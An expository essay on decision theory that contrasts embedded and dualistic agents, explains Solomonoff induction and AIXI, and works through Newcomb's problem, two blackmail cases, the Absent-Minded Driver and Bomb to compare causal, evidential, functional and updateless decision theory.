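# Decision theories, edge cases and agents inside or outside a computable world

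## What does it mean for an agent to stand inside or outside its environment?

Decision theory is the branch of philosophy, economics and computer science that studies choice. *A* decision theory is a general rule for identifying the best action for an agent with given beliefs and preferences. Competing rules lead to the same actions in everyday circumstances, so philosophers use a small set of unusual problems to tell them apart. Much of the formal work on choice also tacitly assumes that the agent is separate from what it acts on.

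### Alexei and Emmy

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain the assumption with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only on the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pictures. He can hold every game he might be playing in his head in full, and is uncertain only about which one he is playing. His task is to find the button presses that bring the most reward. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game.

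Emmy is part of the world she is trying to affect. Four things change for her.

1. She has no well-defined input and output channels. Alexei can compare what the game would do under each press. Emmy's action is one more fact about her environment, and since she takes only one action in the end, it is unclear what it means for that action to be better than the ones she did not take.
2. She is smaller than her environment, so she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. Standard Bayesian learning starts from a large collection of complete models and strikes out those that observation contradicts. Emmy has no room for even one.
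3. She can reason about herself and improve herself, and she then needs some assurance that the improved Emmy will still pursue her goals.
4. She consists of the same sort of parts as everything around her. Those parts can change, and a part that she sets to work on a subgoal may end up working against her.

Demski and Garrabrant point out that the four overlap. An environment much larger than Emmy can contain copies of her, and if a copy elsewhere does whatever she does, it is hard to say where her output channel ends.

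Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei *dualistic* and agents like Emmy *embedded*. Some authors call dualistic agents "Cartesian". *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) calls them "decoupled", and uses "universe" for the environment together with the agent. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) models Emmy's situation as a computation that, among other things, simulates the agent.

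Dualism is often harmless. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) consider it accurate for a program that plays chess or Go, because the board contains no information about the program except its moves. Dualism fails when the environment contains other information about the agent. An action can then both influence the world and provide evidence about it. Their example is looking at cat pictures, which is a way to procrastinate and may also be evidence of bad air in the room.

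### One interaction, written out

An agent's *environment* is whatever receives its actions and responds to them. Suppose the environment is a machine with two buttons, a lamp and a coin slot. The left button pays out a coin with probability 0.8 and the right button with probability 0.3. The lamp turns green when the machine pays and red when it does not. The *agent* chooses which button to press without knowing these probabilities. After each press, the machine returns a *percept*, which consists of an observation (the colour of the lamp) and a reward (1 or 0 coins). The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose its next action from the record so far. In this example, it presses a random button first, then repeats any press that paid and switches after any press that did not.

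- Step 1: the policy picks the right button, with probability 0.5. The machine returns a red lamp and no coin, with probability 0.7.
- Step 2: the last press did not pay, so the policy switches to the left button, with certainty. The machine returns a green lamp and a coin, with probability 0.8.
- Step 3: the last press paid, so the policy stays with the left button, again with certainty. The machine returns another green lamp and another coin, with probability 0.8.

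The *history* is this complete record of actions and percepts. Its probability is the product of six numbers, three from the agent (0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5) and three from the machine (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.448), which gives 0.224. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, write the machine's part as $\nu(e_{1:t} \parallel a_{1:t})$, the probability that environment $\nu$ returns the percepts $e_1$ to $e_t$ when the agent's actions are $a_1$ to $a_t$. The double bar separates the percepts, which are assigned a probability, from the actions, which are taken as given. The machine's part is therefore 0.448 regardless of who pressed the buttons or why. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, therefore warn that an environment in this sense is not a joint probability distribution over actions and percepts.

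A *utility* function scores histories. Here the score is the number of coins, so the history above scores 2. A policy's expected utility is its average score over all possible histories, weighted by their probabilities. Over three steps, the repeat-or-switch policy has an expected utility of about 1.91. Always pressing left gives 2.4, the highest possible on this machine. An agent that does not know how the machine works has to learn that left is the better button, and to do that it needs hypotheses about what sort of machine it might be facing.

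### What a computer can approximate

The range of hypotheses an agent can consider depends on what can be calculated, and three grades of calculability matter here. A quantity is *computable* if some program can output it to any requested precision and then stop. The 1.91 is computable because a program can list the 64 three-step histories that the machine allows, multiply, add and stop.

A quantity is *lower semicomputable* if a program can approximate it from below. Suppose a universal computer, one that can run any program, is given coin flips as its program, and let $M(x)$ be the probability that its output begins with the string $x$. The flips produce a given program of $\ell$ bits with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so $M(x)$ is the sum of these probabilities over all programs that print $x$, whatever they print afterwards. To approximate $M(x)$, we can run all programs in parallel and add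 $2^{-\ell}$ each time one of them has printed $x$. The running total never falls, and it approaches $M(x)$. But there is no general way to tell how far the total still is from $M(x)$, because a program that has run for a billion steps without printing $x$ may still print it later.

*Limit computable* is weaker still. If the string $x$ has appeared, the probability that $y$ comes next is $M(xy)/M(x)$. A program can approach the numerator and denominator only from below, and as the two estimates rise, their ratio may go up or down. The ratio converges to the right value, but the error at any stage is unknown. Leike and Hutter compare the program that produces such estimates to an anytime algorithm, which gives a preliminary answer whenever it is stopped.

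### Solomonoff induction

Prediction by this ratio is *Solomonoff induction*, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. Every program is a hypothesis about where the data come from. Programs that print something at odds with the data drop out of the sum, and the rest keep their weights, so a 10-bit program that fits the data counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit program that fits them equally well. Simplicity, in the sense of short description, does all the work of a prior opinion. One can also write $M$ as a weighted mixture of all lower semicomputable hypotheses, including those that give only probabilities for the next symbol. (Strictly speaking these are *semimeasures*. Some programs stop printing, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols may add up to less than one.)

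Solomonoff induction's predictions converge to the correct ones whenever the data come from a computable process, deterministic or random. Leike and Hutter also cite a bound on its errors. If a predictor that knows the true process makes $E$ errors, Solomonoff induction makes, in expectation, $E$ plus a term of the order of $\sqrt{E}$. The guarantee requires the true process to be among the learner's hypotheses, and a learning problem that meets this condition is called *realizable*.

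Leike and Hutter prove that no program can compute these predictions exactly. Suppose one did. A second program could then consult it before each bit and print a bit that the first gave a probability of at most 1/2. After $t$ bits, $M$ would give the resulting string a probability of at most $2^{-t}$. But the second program has a fixed length $L$, so $M$ must give its output a probability of at least $2^{-L}$, which is a contradiction once $t$ exceeds $L$. A predictor that learns every computable process therefore cannot be computable itself, so it is outside the class of processes it learns, as Alexei is outside his games.

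### AIXI, and where the actions come in

AIXI, the ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, combines Solomonoff's way of weighing hypotheses with planning. In the form that Demski and Garrabrant give, its action at step $k$ of a life of $m$ steps is

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \,[r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

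The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is a universal computer, and $q$ is a program of length $\ell(q)$ that might be the environment. The last sum adds up the weights of all the programs that return exactly the observations and rewards $o_1 r_1$ to $o_m r_m$ when they receive the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. The square brackets contain the total reward from the present step to the last. The alternating sums and maxima in front of them describe the agent's planning. Working back from the last step, the agent averages over the percepts, which it does not control, and chooses the best action at each step.

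If we remove $a_1 \ldots a_m$ from $U(q, a_1 \ldots a_m)$, the last sum becomes Solomonoff's $M$. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) therefore describes this sum as a generalisation of $M$ that includes actions. A program $q$ has to reproduce every percept in the history, but it does not have to reproduce the actions because it reads them as input, just as Alexei's console reads his controller. An AIXI agent at the coin machine would work out from the record that the left button is the better one, but it would not assign a probability to its own first press having been on the right.

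Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist for this reason, and they too compare it to someone playing a video game. Events in the environment can change AIXI's actions but cannot overwrite its policy. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal only in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward on average over all computable environments, weighted as above. Another agent may well do better in a given environment. Leike and Hutter report that AIXI is limit computable if its actions need only be nearly optimal.

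### Newcomb's problem and four rules for it

Treating actions as free inputs causes no trouble as long as the environment depends on the agent only through its actions. That condition fails in Newcomb's problem, which William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick first analyzed in print in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which the agent faces a transparent box containing 1,000 dollars and an opaque box containing either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already filled the boxes and left. She put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box.

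| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Taking both boxes yields 1,000 dollars more in each column. Yet agents who take one box receive 990,000 dollars on average, while agents who take both receive 11,000.

Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), an agent should choose the action whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. The agent cannot now change what is in the box, so it should take both boxes.

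An agent following *evidential decision theory* (EDT) treats its own action as evidence about the world and chooses the action with the highest expected utility given that evidence. Taking only the opaque box is very good evidence that the million is inside, so an EDT agent takes only that box.

*Functional decision theory* (FDT) is Yudkowsky and Soares's own proposal. An FDT agent chooses as if it were setting the output of the mathematical function that its decision process computes, wherever that function is computed. The predictor's model of the agent computes the same function, much as two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe give the same answer to the same sum, so the agent takes one box.

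*Updateless decision theory* (UDT), which also takes one box, goes back to Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). In that paper, a program chooses the output of its own source code by considering every place where the world runs that code, without first updating its probabilities on what it has observed. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) sets out a later form, in which the program picks the best complete mapping from inputs to outputs in advance and then looks up the entry for the input it receives.

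Philosophers have not settled which answer is right. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2009 survey with 931 responses, in which 31.4% favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% taking one. Isaacs and Levinstein still call the question controversial in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2024).

### Edge cases and heuristic systems

An agent that knows the odds at the coin machine presses left under all four rules. Yudkowsky and Soares say that CDT, EDT and FDT agree in this way when events correlate with the agent's action if and only if the action causes them. In Newcomb's problem, the million correlates with the agent's choice, but the choice does not cause it to be there. An *edge case* is a decision problem like this one, where rules that ordinarily agree give different answers.

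Edge cases need not be rare. Everitt and colleagues find the same structure when employers judge how far to trust an employee or parents guess what their children are up to, and they add that someone predicting an AI may have its source code. The predictor doesn't have to be very accurate either. With the payoffs in the table, EDT favours one box as soon as her accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

Real agents seldom work through any of these rules. The economist Herbert Simon wanted to replace the perfectly rational "economic man" with behaviour that fits the information and computing power organisms have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* surveys the research that grew out of this programme. Here, a *heuristic system* is one that pursues a goal by shortcuts, without computing the best action exactly. The repeat-or-switch policy is a very small example. It contains no probabilities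 and no model of the machine, but it still collects about four fifths as many coins as the best policy would.

Suppose this policy faces Newcomb's problem repeatedly, and "it paid" means that the million turned up. After taking one box, it nearly always finds the million and repeats its choice; after taking both, it nearly always misses the million and switches. It ends up taking one box 99% of the time, so an observer might well conclude that it follows EDT. Now suppose "it paid" means that any money turned up. Taking both boxes always yields at least $1,000, so once the policy tries both, it keeps taking both, and the observer concludes that it follows CDT, even though neither version weighs evidence or traces causes.

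Conversely, one theory can yield either answer. *Decision theories as heuristics*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the usual stories about Newcomb's problem apply CDT and EDT as rules of thumb to the most obvious features of the case. A causal reasoner who does not understand exactly how the predictor works might assign some probability to a causal link between the choice and the box. At these payoffs, a probability above one in a thousand makes CDT favour taking one box. Commenters on the post objected that one must identify the ideal before knowing what a heuristic approximates.

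So it is an open question whether an agent's verdict on an edge case can be separated from the procedure that produces it, and whether the name of a decision theory refers to the procedure or only to the pattern of verdicts. An agent with unlimited computation seems to be the easy case, because it can follow a theory exactly, without shortcuts. AIXI is the standard model of such an agent. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that AIXI's ideal policy maximises expected reward without taking the agent's own computation into account. AIXI can ignore its computation because none of it happens in the world it acts on. Emmy's computation does happen in the world she acts on, which raises the question of what a theory built for Alexei gets wrong about her.

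## Is a decision theory a procedure that an agent runs, or a description of how it handles unusual cases?

Nobody works through a decision theory before every choice. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill (2019) writes that he does not run CDT, EDT or FDT and is very glad, because his brain could not handle the calculations. Even on the rare occasions when he works out an expected value, he leaves out most of the possible actions and states of the world, since considering them all would take years. Yet he and his opponents argue at length over which of the three theories is correct, so their dispute cannot be only about the steps anyone carries out.

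### Theories as labels for verdicts

On one view, agents only ever run heuristic systems, and a decision theory classifies those systems, usually by how they handle edge cases. Calling a program an FDT agent is then like calling an animal nocturnal, which describes when the animal is active without explaining what wakes it.

This classification needs more than one test, since EDT and FDT agree on Newcomb's problem. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes two more tests. In both, an artificial agent plays the stock market, and an honest researcher with its source code can predict it perfectly.

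In *Evidential Blackmail*, an agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher finds out whether the scandal is real and predicts whether the agent would pay $100 million if sent a particular message. The researcher sends the message only if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. In the message, the researcher explains this arrangement and asks for the money. An EDT agent pays because paying is evidence that there is no scandal, and losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. A CDT agent refuses because paying cannot affect whether the scandal happened.

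In *Counterfactual Blackmail*, a researcher has a virus that will crash the market and cost the agent at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million within a day. The researcher will release the virus only if the agent is nearly certain to pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper than refusing, so a CDT agent pays. The researcher can foresee this and so releases the virus, but never sends the demand to an agent that would refuse.

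| | Newcomb's problem | Evidential Blackmail | Counterfactual Blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | takes both boxes | refuses | pays |
| EDT | takes one box | pays | pays |
| FDT | takes one box | refuses | refuses |

Each theory now has its own row. A program that matches the bottom row counts as an FDT agent whether it reasons about mathematical functions, looks up its answers in a list, or has merely learned never to give in to threats. This view is attractive because it lets us classify programs without examining how they work. It also allows for an agent to which the usual edge cases may not apply, such as one with unlimited computation that no predictor in its world could simulate.

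But three tests with two answers each allow eight patterns, and the theories account for only three of them. None of the theories matches a program that takes both boxes and refuses both blackmailers, although a heuristic system could easily behave like that. More importantly, a philosopher who defends CDT thinks that taking both boxes is *right*, not just that a certain class of agents does it, and we cannot tell from a table of verdicts whether it is right.

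### Theories as rules of thumb

*Decision theories as heuristics* treats the names of decision theories as referring to crude procedures. A causal reasoner who thinks harder about Newcomb's problem may come to suspect a hidden causal link. Similarly, an evidential reasoner who thinks harder can consider not only the predictor's record but also all the evidence that choices never affect the past, and any evidence that the boxes are already locked. The post suggests that she could conceivably end up taking both boxes.

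At the usual payoffs, this would require her to conclude that her choice changes the probability of getting the million by less than a tenth of a percentage point. That is a strong conclusion to draw about a predictor who has been right 99% of the time. Still, the post explains why people can discuss Newcomb's problem without asking for further details: the simple versions of the rules give the same answers however the details are filled in.

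If the theories are heuristics, we can also ask practical questions, such as how much computation and how detailed a description of the situation each one needs. The post's sample hypothesis is that CDT is the best procedure when there are no other agents, or only agents simple enough to model well, and that UDT is best when the other agents are too complex to model well.

Nate Soares objected in a reply to the post, which had discussed his essay *Newcomblike problems are the norm* (2014). He agreed that the choice is connected to the contents of the box, but denied that a more careful causal reasoner would find the connection, because it is not causal. Suppose you roll a die, write the result on two slips of paper, seal each in an envelope, and send one to Alpha Centauri. When you open the envelope you kept, you learn at once what is in the distant one, although nothing has passed between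 them. Soares argued that an agent needs a model of the world that includes connections of this kind. He thought CDT is right to compare alternatives and pick the best, but constructs the alternatives wrongly.

If Soares is right, a causal reasoner who knows exactly how the predictor works will take both boxes however long it deliberates, because it can no longer rely on some remaining probability of a causal link. Soares also complained that EDT is underspecified, and that different ways of completing it make it equivalent to CDT or to UDT. The post's author drew the opposite conclusion from this, arguing that if people confidently report what EDT implies when nobody has fully specified it, they must be using it as a heuristic, perhaps without noticing.

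### Does the ideal have to come first?

Soares's other reply was that we don't yet know what our heuristics are supposed to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein argue that this should be settled first. They say that defining a good decision requires defining a process that takes a description of an environment and an agent within it, and identifies the best action available to that agent. They concede that nobody could run such a process, but argue that someone who can't state what the best decision is in theory is probably not ready to build heuristics that look for it in practice. A decision theory in this sense is a procedure only as a mathematical object, with well-defined steps that no machine will ever carry out.

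Soares and Fallenstein do not think that testing can replace a definition of the best action. Their example is a 2002 genetic algorithm meant to evolve an oscillating circuit. It instead turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio, which picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers. A system that acts in the real world can reach situations its designers never imagined, and they then need a theoretical reason to expect good decisions from it. This is also why Soares and Fallenstein care about edge cases, since the definition has to be correct in all of them, however rare.

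*Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, gives decision theory a more modest role, as a logic of consistent choice under uncertainty and a benchmark that shows where human heuristics depart from coherence. Experiments in which people violate the theory's axioms are therefore no objection to it. Such a benchmark is useful, but it doesn't settle the present dispute, because consistency alone doesn't determine how many boxes an agent should take.

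*Decision theories as heuristics* expresses some doubt that the ideal must come first. Given a model of the world and a measure of value, we can work out how well an agent does when it uses a particular heuristic. With the coin machine, for example, the repeat-or-switch policy earns more over three presses than pressing at random does (1.91 coins on average against 1.65), and we can tell this without knowing what the best possible policy earns.

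Results are harder to compare in the edge cases because the comparison depends on which agents we count, and we can't determine from the results which ones to count. In Evidential Blackmail, an agent that would pay loses $100 million when there is no scandal and $150 million when there is one, for an average loss of $100.2 million. An agent that would refuse loses money only in a scandal, for an average loss of $0.6 million. If we count all agents, refusing looks far better. If we count only the agents that receive the message, those that pay have lost $100 million each and those that refuse have lost $150 million each, so paying looks better.

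*Winning isn't enough* (2024), a post that Jesse Clifton co-wrote, finds no definition of "good performance" that both respects an agent's ultimate goals and gives it much guidance. One possible definition is that a heuristic performs well if its utility converges quickly enough to a high value. But a guarantee of convergence gives an agent little guidance on a problem it will face only once.

Not every dispute about edge cases comes from confusing heuristics with ideals. *Decision theories as heuristics* accepts the *Absent-Minded Driver*, which Wei Dai had discussed on LessWrong in 2009, as a clear exception. A driver will come to two junctions that look the same, and at each one she cannot remember whether she has already passed the other. Suppose that turning off at the first is worth 0 to her, turning off at the second 4, and driving past both 1. If she has to adopt a definite plan before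 setting out, she plans to drive on, because always driving on is worth 1 and always turning off is worth 0.

Now she reaches a junction. Her plan takes her past both, so she thinks it equally likely to be either one. Turning off therefore seems to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, which is better than the 1 she gets by driving on. But if she accepts this argument, she will accept it at the first junction and get 0.

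Planning with a coin or a die helps. If she drives on with probability $p$ at each junction, her expected value is

$$4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2,$$

which is highest at $p = 2/3$, where it equals 4/3. UDT gives this answer because it compares whole policies from the point of view of the start of the journey. The driver has no shortage of computing power, and there is no predictor or other agent in the story. One of the replies to the post used it for just this reason, to show that UDT is not only for dealing with other agents. The open question is which of two simple calculations she ought to do, and no amount of care in carrying them out will answer it.

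### Standards and methods

MacAskill draws on a distinction from moral philosophy between a *criterion of rightness*, which is a standard for judging acts, and a *decision procedure*, which is a method for choosing them. In chess, a player wins by checkmating the opponent, but is more likely to do so by following rules like "don't get your queen out too early" than by thinking only about checkmate. Similarly, act utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that maximises total wellbeing, but they may do best by this standard if they almost never lie and do not stop to calculate. Learning that utilitarianism is true might even make some people worse at maximising wellbeing.

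According to MacAskill, CDT and EDT are criteria of rightness. They apply to acts directly, however the agent chose them. A person could choose correctly by CDT's standard all her life without having heard of it.

If standards and methods are separate, a good method can produce a bad act. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad 2022) gives the example of someone who books a hotel room for a conference by *satisficing*, which means taking the first option that is good enough. She wants a room under $150 with at least three stars and breakfast, within five miles of the conference. She passes up an excellent room at $100 because it is six miles away, then books a barely satisfactory one at the top of her price range. Her way of searching was sensible, because looking at every room and weighing every feature would have taken more effort than it was worth. Yet she would probably choose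 the $100 room if she saw the two side by side.

Thorstad calls this the problem of *rational irrationality*. The economist Frank Knight accepted the paradox in 1921, arguing that it is rational to be irrational when deliberating isn't worth the effort. Most theorists of bounded rationality have instead followed Herbert Simon, who called behaviour procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. On this view, the booking is rational because it resulted from a rational search.

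Thorstad thinks that this solution erases distinctions we need. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. They used a quick substitute for the arithmetic and didn't check the result. Checking every quick answer would waste a lot of effort, so a sensible policy for checking will let some errors through. The policy may be rational, but it seems wrong to call the answer "10 cents" rational too. The solution could also lead to a regress. If a booking is rational because the procedure that led to it is rational, we can ask how the agent chose that procedure, and then how she chose her way of choosing it.

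MacAskill prefers to judge acts, rules, dispositions and whole characters separately, each by CDT's standard. He calls this version *global* CDT. He applies it to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Defecting may be the right act even though it may be best to be the sort of person who cooperates, for instance if others can tell what sort of person you are and treat you accordingly. MacAskill rejects the label "rational irrationality" for such cases because the disposition is rational and the act that results from it is irrational, so no single thing is both. By the same reasoning, Thorstad's traveller used a good method but made a bad booking.

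### Bomb

MacAskill's best-known objection to FDT is a case in which the two judgements differ as much as possible. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take Left you will certainly burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you to find out which box you would take. She put the bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that you would take Right. Her predictions are wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note explaining that she predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. You are the last person in the universe, you have a happy life, and nobody will ever predict your choices again.

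We can first evaluate the act itself. Taking Left means a horrible death and taking Right means losing $100, so you should take Right under both CDT and EDT. MacAskill appeals to *Guaranteed Payoffs*, his principle that you should choose the action with the highest utility when you are certain what state the world is in and what each action will bring. He anticipates the objection that a good Bayesian is never completely certain of such things, and replies that a similar principle for near-certainty would work as well.

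An FDT agent takes Left because, if its decision function returned "Left", the simulation would have returned "Left" too, and there would almost certainly have been no bomb.

We score a policy from the time before the prediction. An agent whose policy is to take Left even if it sees a bomb will burn to death only if the predictor errs, which has a probability of $10^{-24}$. An agent whose policy is to take Right pays $100. If burning to death is as bad as losing $D$ dollars, the first policy has an expected cost of $10^{-24} D$ dollars, which is less than $100 if $D$ is below $10^{26}$. An agent that values its life at $10 million would therefore expect to lose only $10^{-17}$ dollars under the first policy.

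One of the replies under MacAskill's post points out that he does not specify whether the simulated agent sees a bomb in Left or an empty box. This affects the calculation because the agent could also follow a third policy, taking Left if it is empty and Right if Left contains a bomb.

| Policy | Simulated agent sees a bomb | Simulated agent sees an empty box |
|---|---|---|
| Always take Left | burns with probability $10^{-24}$ | burns with probability $10^{-24}$ |
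| Always take Right | pays $100 | pays $100 |
| Take Right only on seeing a bomb | almost certainly pays $100 | pays $100 with probability $10^{-24}$ |

If the simulated agent sees an empty box, the third policy is the best because it never leads to death and almost never costs anything. Someone who scores policies will therefore agree with MacAskill that you should take Right when you see the bomb. The two ways of scoring conflict only if the simulated agent sees what you see.

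Suppose FDT does choose Left in Bomb. Abram Demski, who also replied to MacAskill, does not find that choice bizarre. Following UDT, he evaluates policies by their expected utility under the prior, meaning the probabilities that hold before the agent observes anything. He adds that nobody should pose a decision problem without a definite way of getting agents into it, and that we should then grade agents on everything that might happen to them along the way. Bomb includes an error rate, which implies that things could have turned out otherwise, and almost always would have. On this view, condemning FDT for the one fatal case is like condemning a betting strategy because it sometimes loses.

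A critic can answer that a gambler doesn't know she will lose when she places her bet, whereas you can see the bomb. MacAskill gives an everyday example. Suppose your prior was that you prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but you have since tasted both and prefer hummus. He argues that if you choose according to your prior, you should order avocado, which is absurd. Demski replies that a policy can depend on what you learn. Judged by that same prior, "order whichever I turn out to like" does better than "order avocado regardless". In most situations, choosing the best policy in advance and choosing the best act after updating lead to the same choice. They differ when what happens to you depends on what you would have done in other circumstances, as it does in Bomb.

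FDT's defenders hold that critics overlook this dependence. Heighn (2021), in *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, disputes MacAskill's charge that the recommendation is bizarre. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) starts from the assumption that the agent and the predictor depend on the same function. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, describes a more general motive for judging a theory by how its users fare. EDT agents end up richer than CDT agents in the ordinary Newcomb problem, but their success does not carry over to a version with transparent boxes. An EDT agent that sees the million in that version takes both boxes, so the predictor almost never puts the money in the box. A success-first theory is one whose users do well in both versions.

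The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), rejects the idea that agents' choices are rational because agents of their kind fare better. He refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, which rejected it, and later published his reasons. He accepts committing yourself in advance when this pays, but regards it as a different act from the choice you face later, and in Bomb it is too late to commit yourself.

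MacAskill adds that which agents do best depends on the world they live in. In a world where people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would hope his child followed some other theory. He also finds that Yudkowsky and Soares measure success in several ways, including averages over repeated dilemmas and the utility an agent would get in worlds other than its own. He thinks they are most often asking which procedure is best to run, and that FDT, as an answer to that question, is not a rival to CDT and EDT. He expects the best procedure to be far messier than any of the three theories and to depend on the agent's world and computing resources.

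*Decision Theory Anti-realism*, another LessWrong post, concludes that there is no fact about which decision theory is better, and compares the debate to one about the best programming language. The Bomb case supports this only in part. Once we specify whether we are scoring the act or the policy, and what the simulation sees, there is little to dispute about the arithmetic. But Schwarz and MacAskill believe there is a correct answer to what you should do with the bomb in front of you, and the arithmetic does not show that they are wrong.

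To score FDT's policy, we also need to know which function an agent computes. MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about this. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours but shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two calculators compute different functions if the sign means the same thing in both places, but the same function in different notation if it means the opposite there. The circuits don't determine which description is correct, so the physics of a simulation doesn't determine whether it runs "your" algorithm. Demski thinks that other theories face the same difficulty and that FDT only makes it explicit. He points out that UDT is perfectly clear for one-player games, in which we can draw every observation and choice as a tree. But we can draw Bomb as such a tree only after deciding that the simulated choice and your own are the same choice.

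## What can a choice in an unusual case reveal about the rule behind it?

The arguments over Bomb concern what an agent ought to do. An observer who wants to know how an agent works has to infer its rule from its choices. Suppose she watches an agent take only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. She might conclude that it follows EDT, or at least that it doesn't follow CDT. To judge whether either conclusion is justified, we need to know exactly when the two theories recommend different choices.

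### One action and one hidden state

Everitt and colleagues reduce a decision to a single step. The agent takes an action $a$ and receives a percept $e$, which has utility $u(e)$. The environment also has a hidden state $s$, which the agent cannot observe when it chooses. The hidden state may influence both the action and the percept, so the probability of all three together is

$$P(s)\,P(a \mid s)\,P(e \mid s,a).$$

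Here $P(a \mid s)$ is a probability for the agent's own action. Alexei's model of his game has no such term.

The statistician Leonard Savage worked with a dualistic description of this kind. Each action comes with a probability distribution $P_a$ over percepts, and the agent chooses

$$\arg\max_{a} \sum_{e} P_a(e)\,u(e).$$

In chess it is usually clear what $P_a$ should be. It is much less clear when a hidden state influences the action as well as the percept. EDT and CDT are two ways of filling the gap:

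$$\text{EDT:}\quad P_a(e) = P(e \mid a) = \sum_s P(e \mid s,a)\,P(s \mid a)$$

$$\text{CDT:}\quad P_a(e) = P(e \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = \sum_s P(e \mid s,a)\,P(s)$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, stands for an intervention that sets the action from outside. The intervention deletes the factor $P(a \mid s)$, so the action no longer carries information about its usual causes.

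The formulas differ in one place, where EDT has $P(s \mid a)$ and CDT has $P(s)$. If we write $U(s,a)$ for the expected utility of action $a$ when the hidden state is $s$, and subtract one value from the other, we get

$$V_{\text{EDT}}(a) - V_{\text{CDT}}(a) = \sum_s \big[P(s \mid a) - P(s)\big]\,U(s,a).$$

When $P(s \mid a)$ equals $P(s)$ for every state and action, the difference is zero and the two theories rank all actions alike. They can disagree only if the action is evidence about something it does not cause. Even then, the difference may be too small to change which action ranks highest.

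Defenders of CDT argue that an action under my control should not change my beliefs about things it doesn't affect. Defenders of EDT reply that if people in one hidden state are more likely to act this way than people in another, my action is evidence about my state, regardless of what causes what. Unlike CDT, EDT also requires conditioning on each action, which is impossible if the action has probability zero. An EDT agent that is certain it will take one box therefore cannot work out what taking both would be worth. For this reason, Everitt and colleagues require the agent's model to give every action a nonzero probability.

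### Newcomb's problem and the kitten

In Newcomb's problem the hidden state is the content of the opaque box. Everitt and colleagues give "full" and "empty" a prior probability of one half each. If the predictor is right with probability $p$, Bayes' rule makes the box full with probability $p$ given that the agent takes one box, and with probability $1-p$ given that it takes both. The EDT values are

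- one box: $1{,}000{,}000\,p$
- both boxes: $1{,}000 + 1{,}000{,}000\,(1-p)$

Taking one box is better when $2{,}000{,}000\,p$ exceeds 1,001,000, that is, when $p$ exceeds 0.5005. Under CDT, the box is full with probability one half whatever the agent does, so taking one box is worth 500,000 dollars and taking both is worth 501,000. A different prior would change both figures by the same amount, so the gap would still be 1,000 dollars.

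Now suppose the CDT agent is not quite sure that its choice has no effect on the box. It gives credence $q$ to a hidden causal link, by which taking one box fills it and taking both empties it. Otherwise the contents do not depend on the choice, and the box is full with some probability $f$. The CDT values become

- one box: $1{,}000{,}000\,q + 1{,}000{,}000\,(1-q)f$
- both boxes: $1{,}000 + 1{,}000{,}000\,(1-q)f$

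The terms with $f$ cancel, and one box is better as soon as $q$ exceeds 0.001.

The two thresholds are the same. If the predictor is right with probability 0.5005, the million is more likely by 0.5005 − 0.4995 = 0.001 when the agent takes one box. In both calculations the agent gives up 1,000 dollars for a higher chance of getting 1,000,000, which is worthwhile if the chance rises by more than a thousandth. An agent following EDT counts any increase that its choice indicates, while one following CDT counts only an increase that its choice causes.

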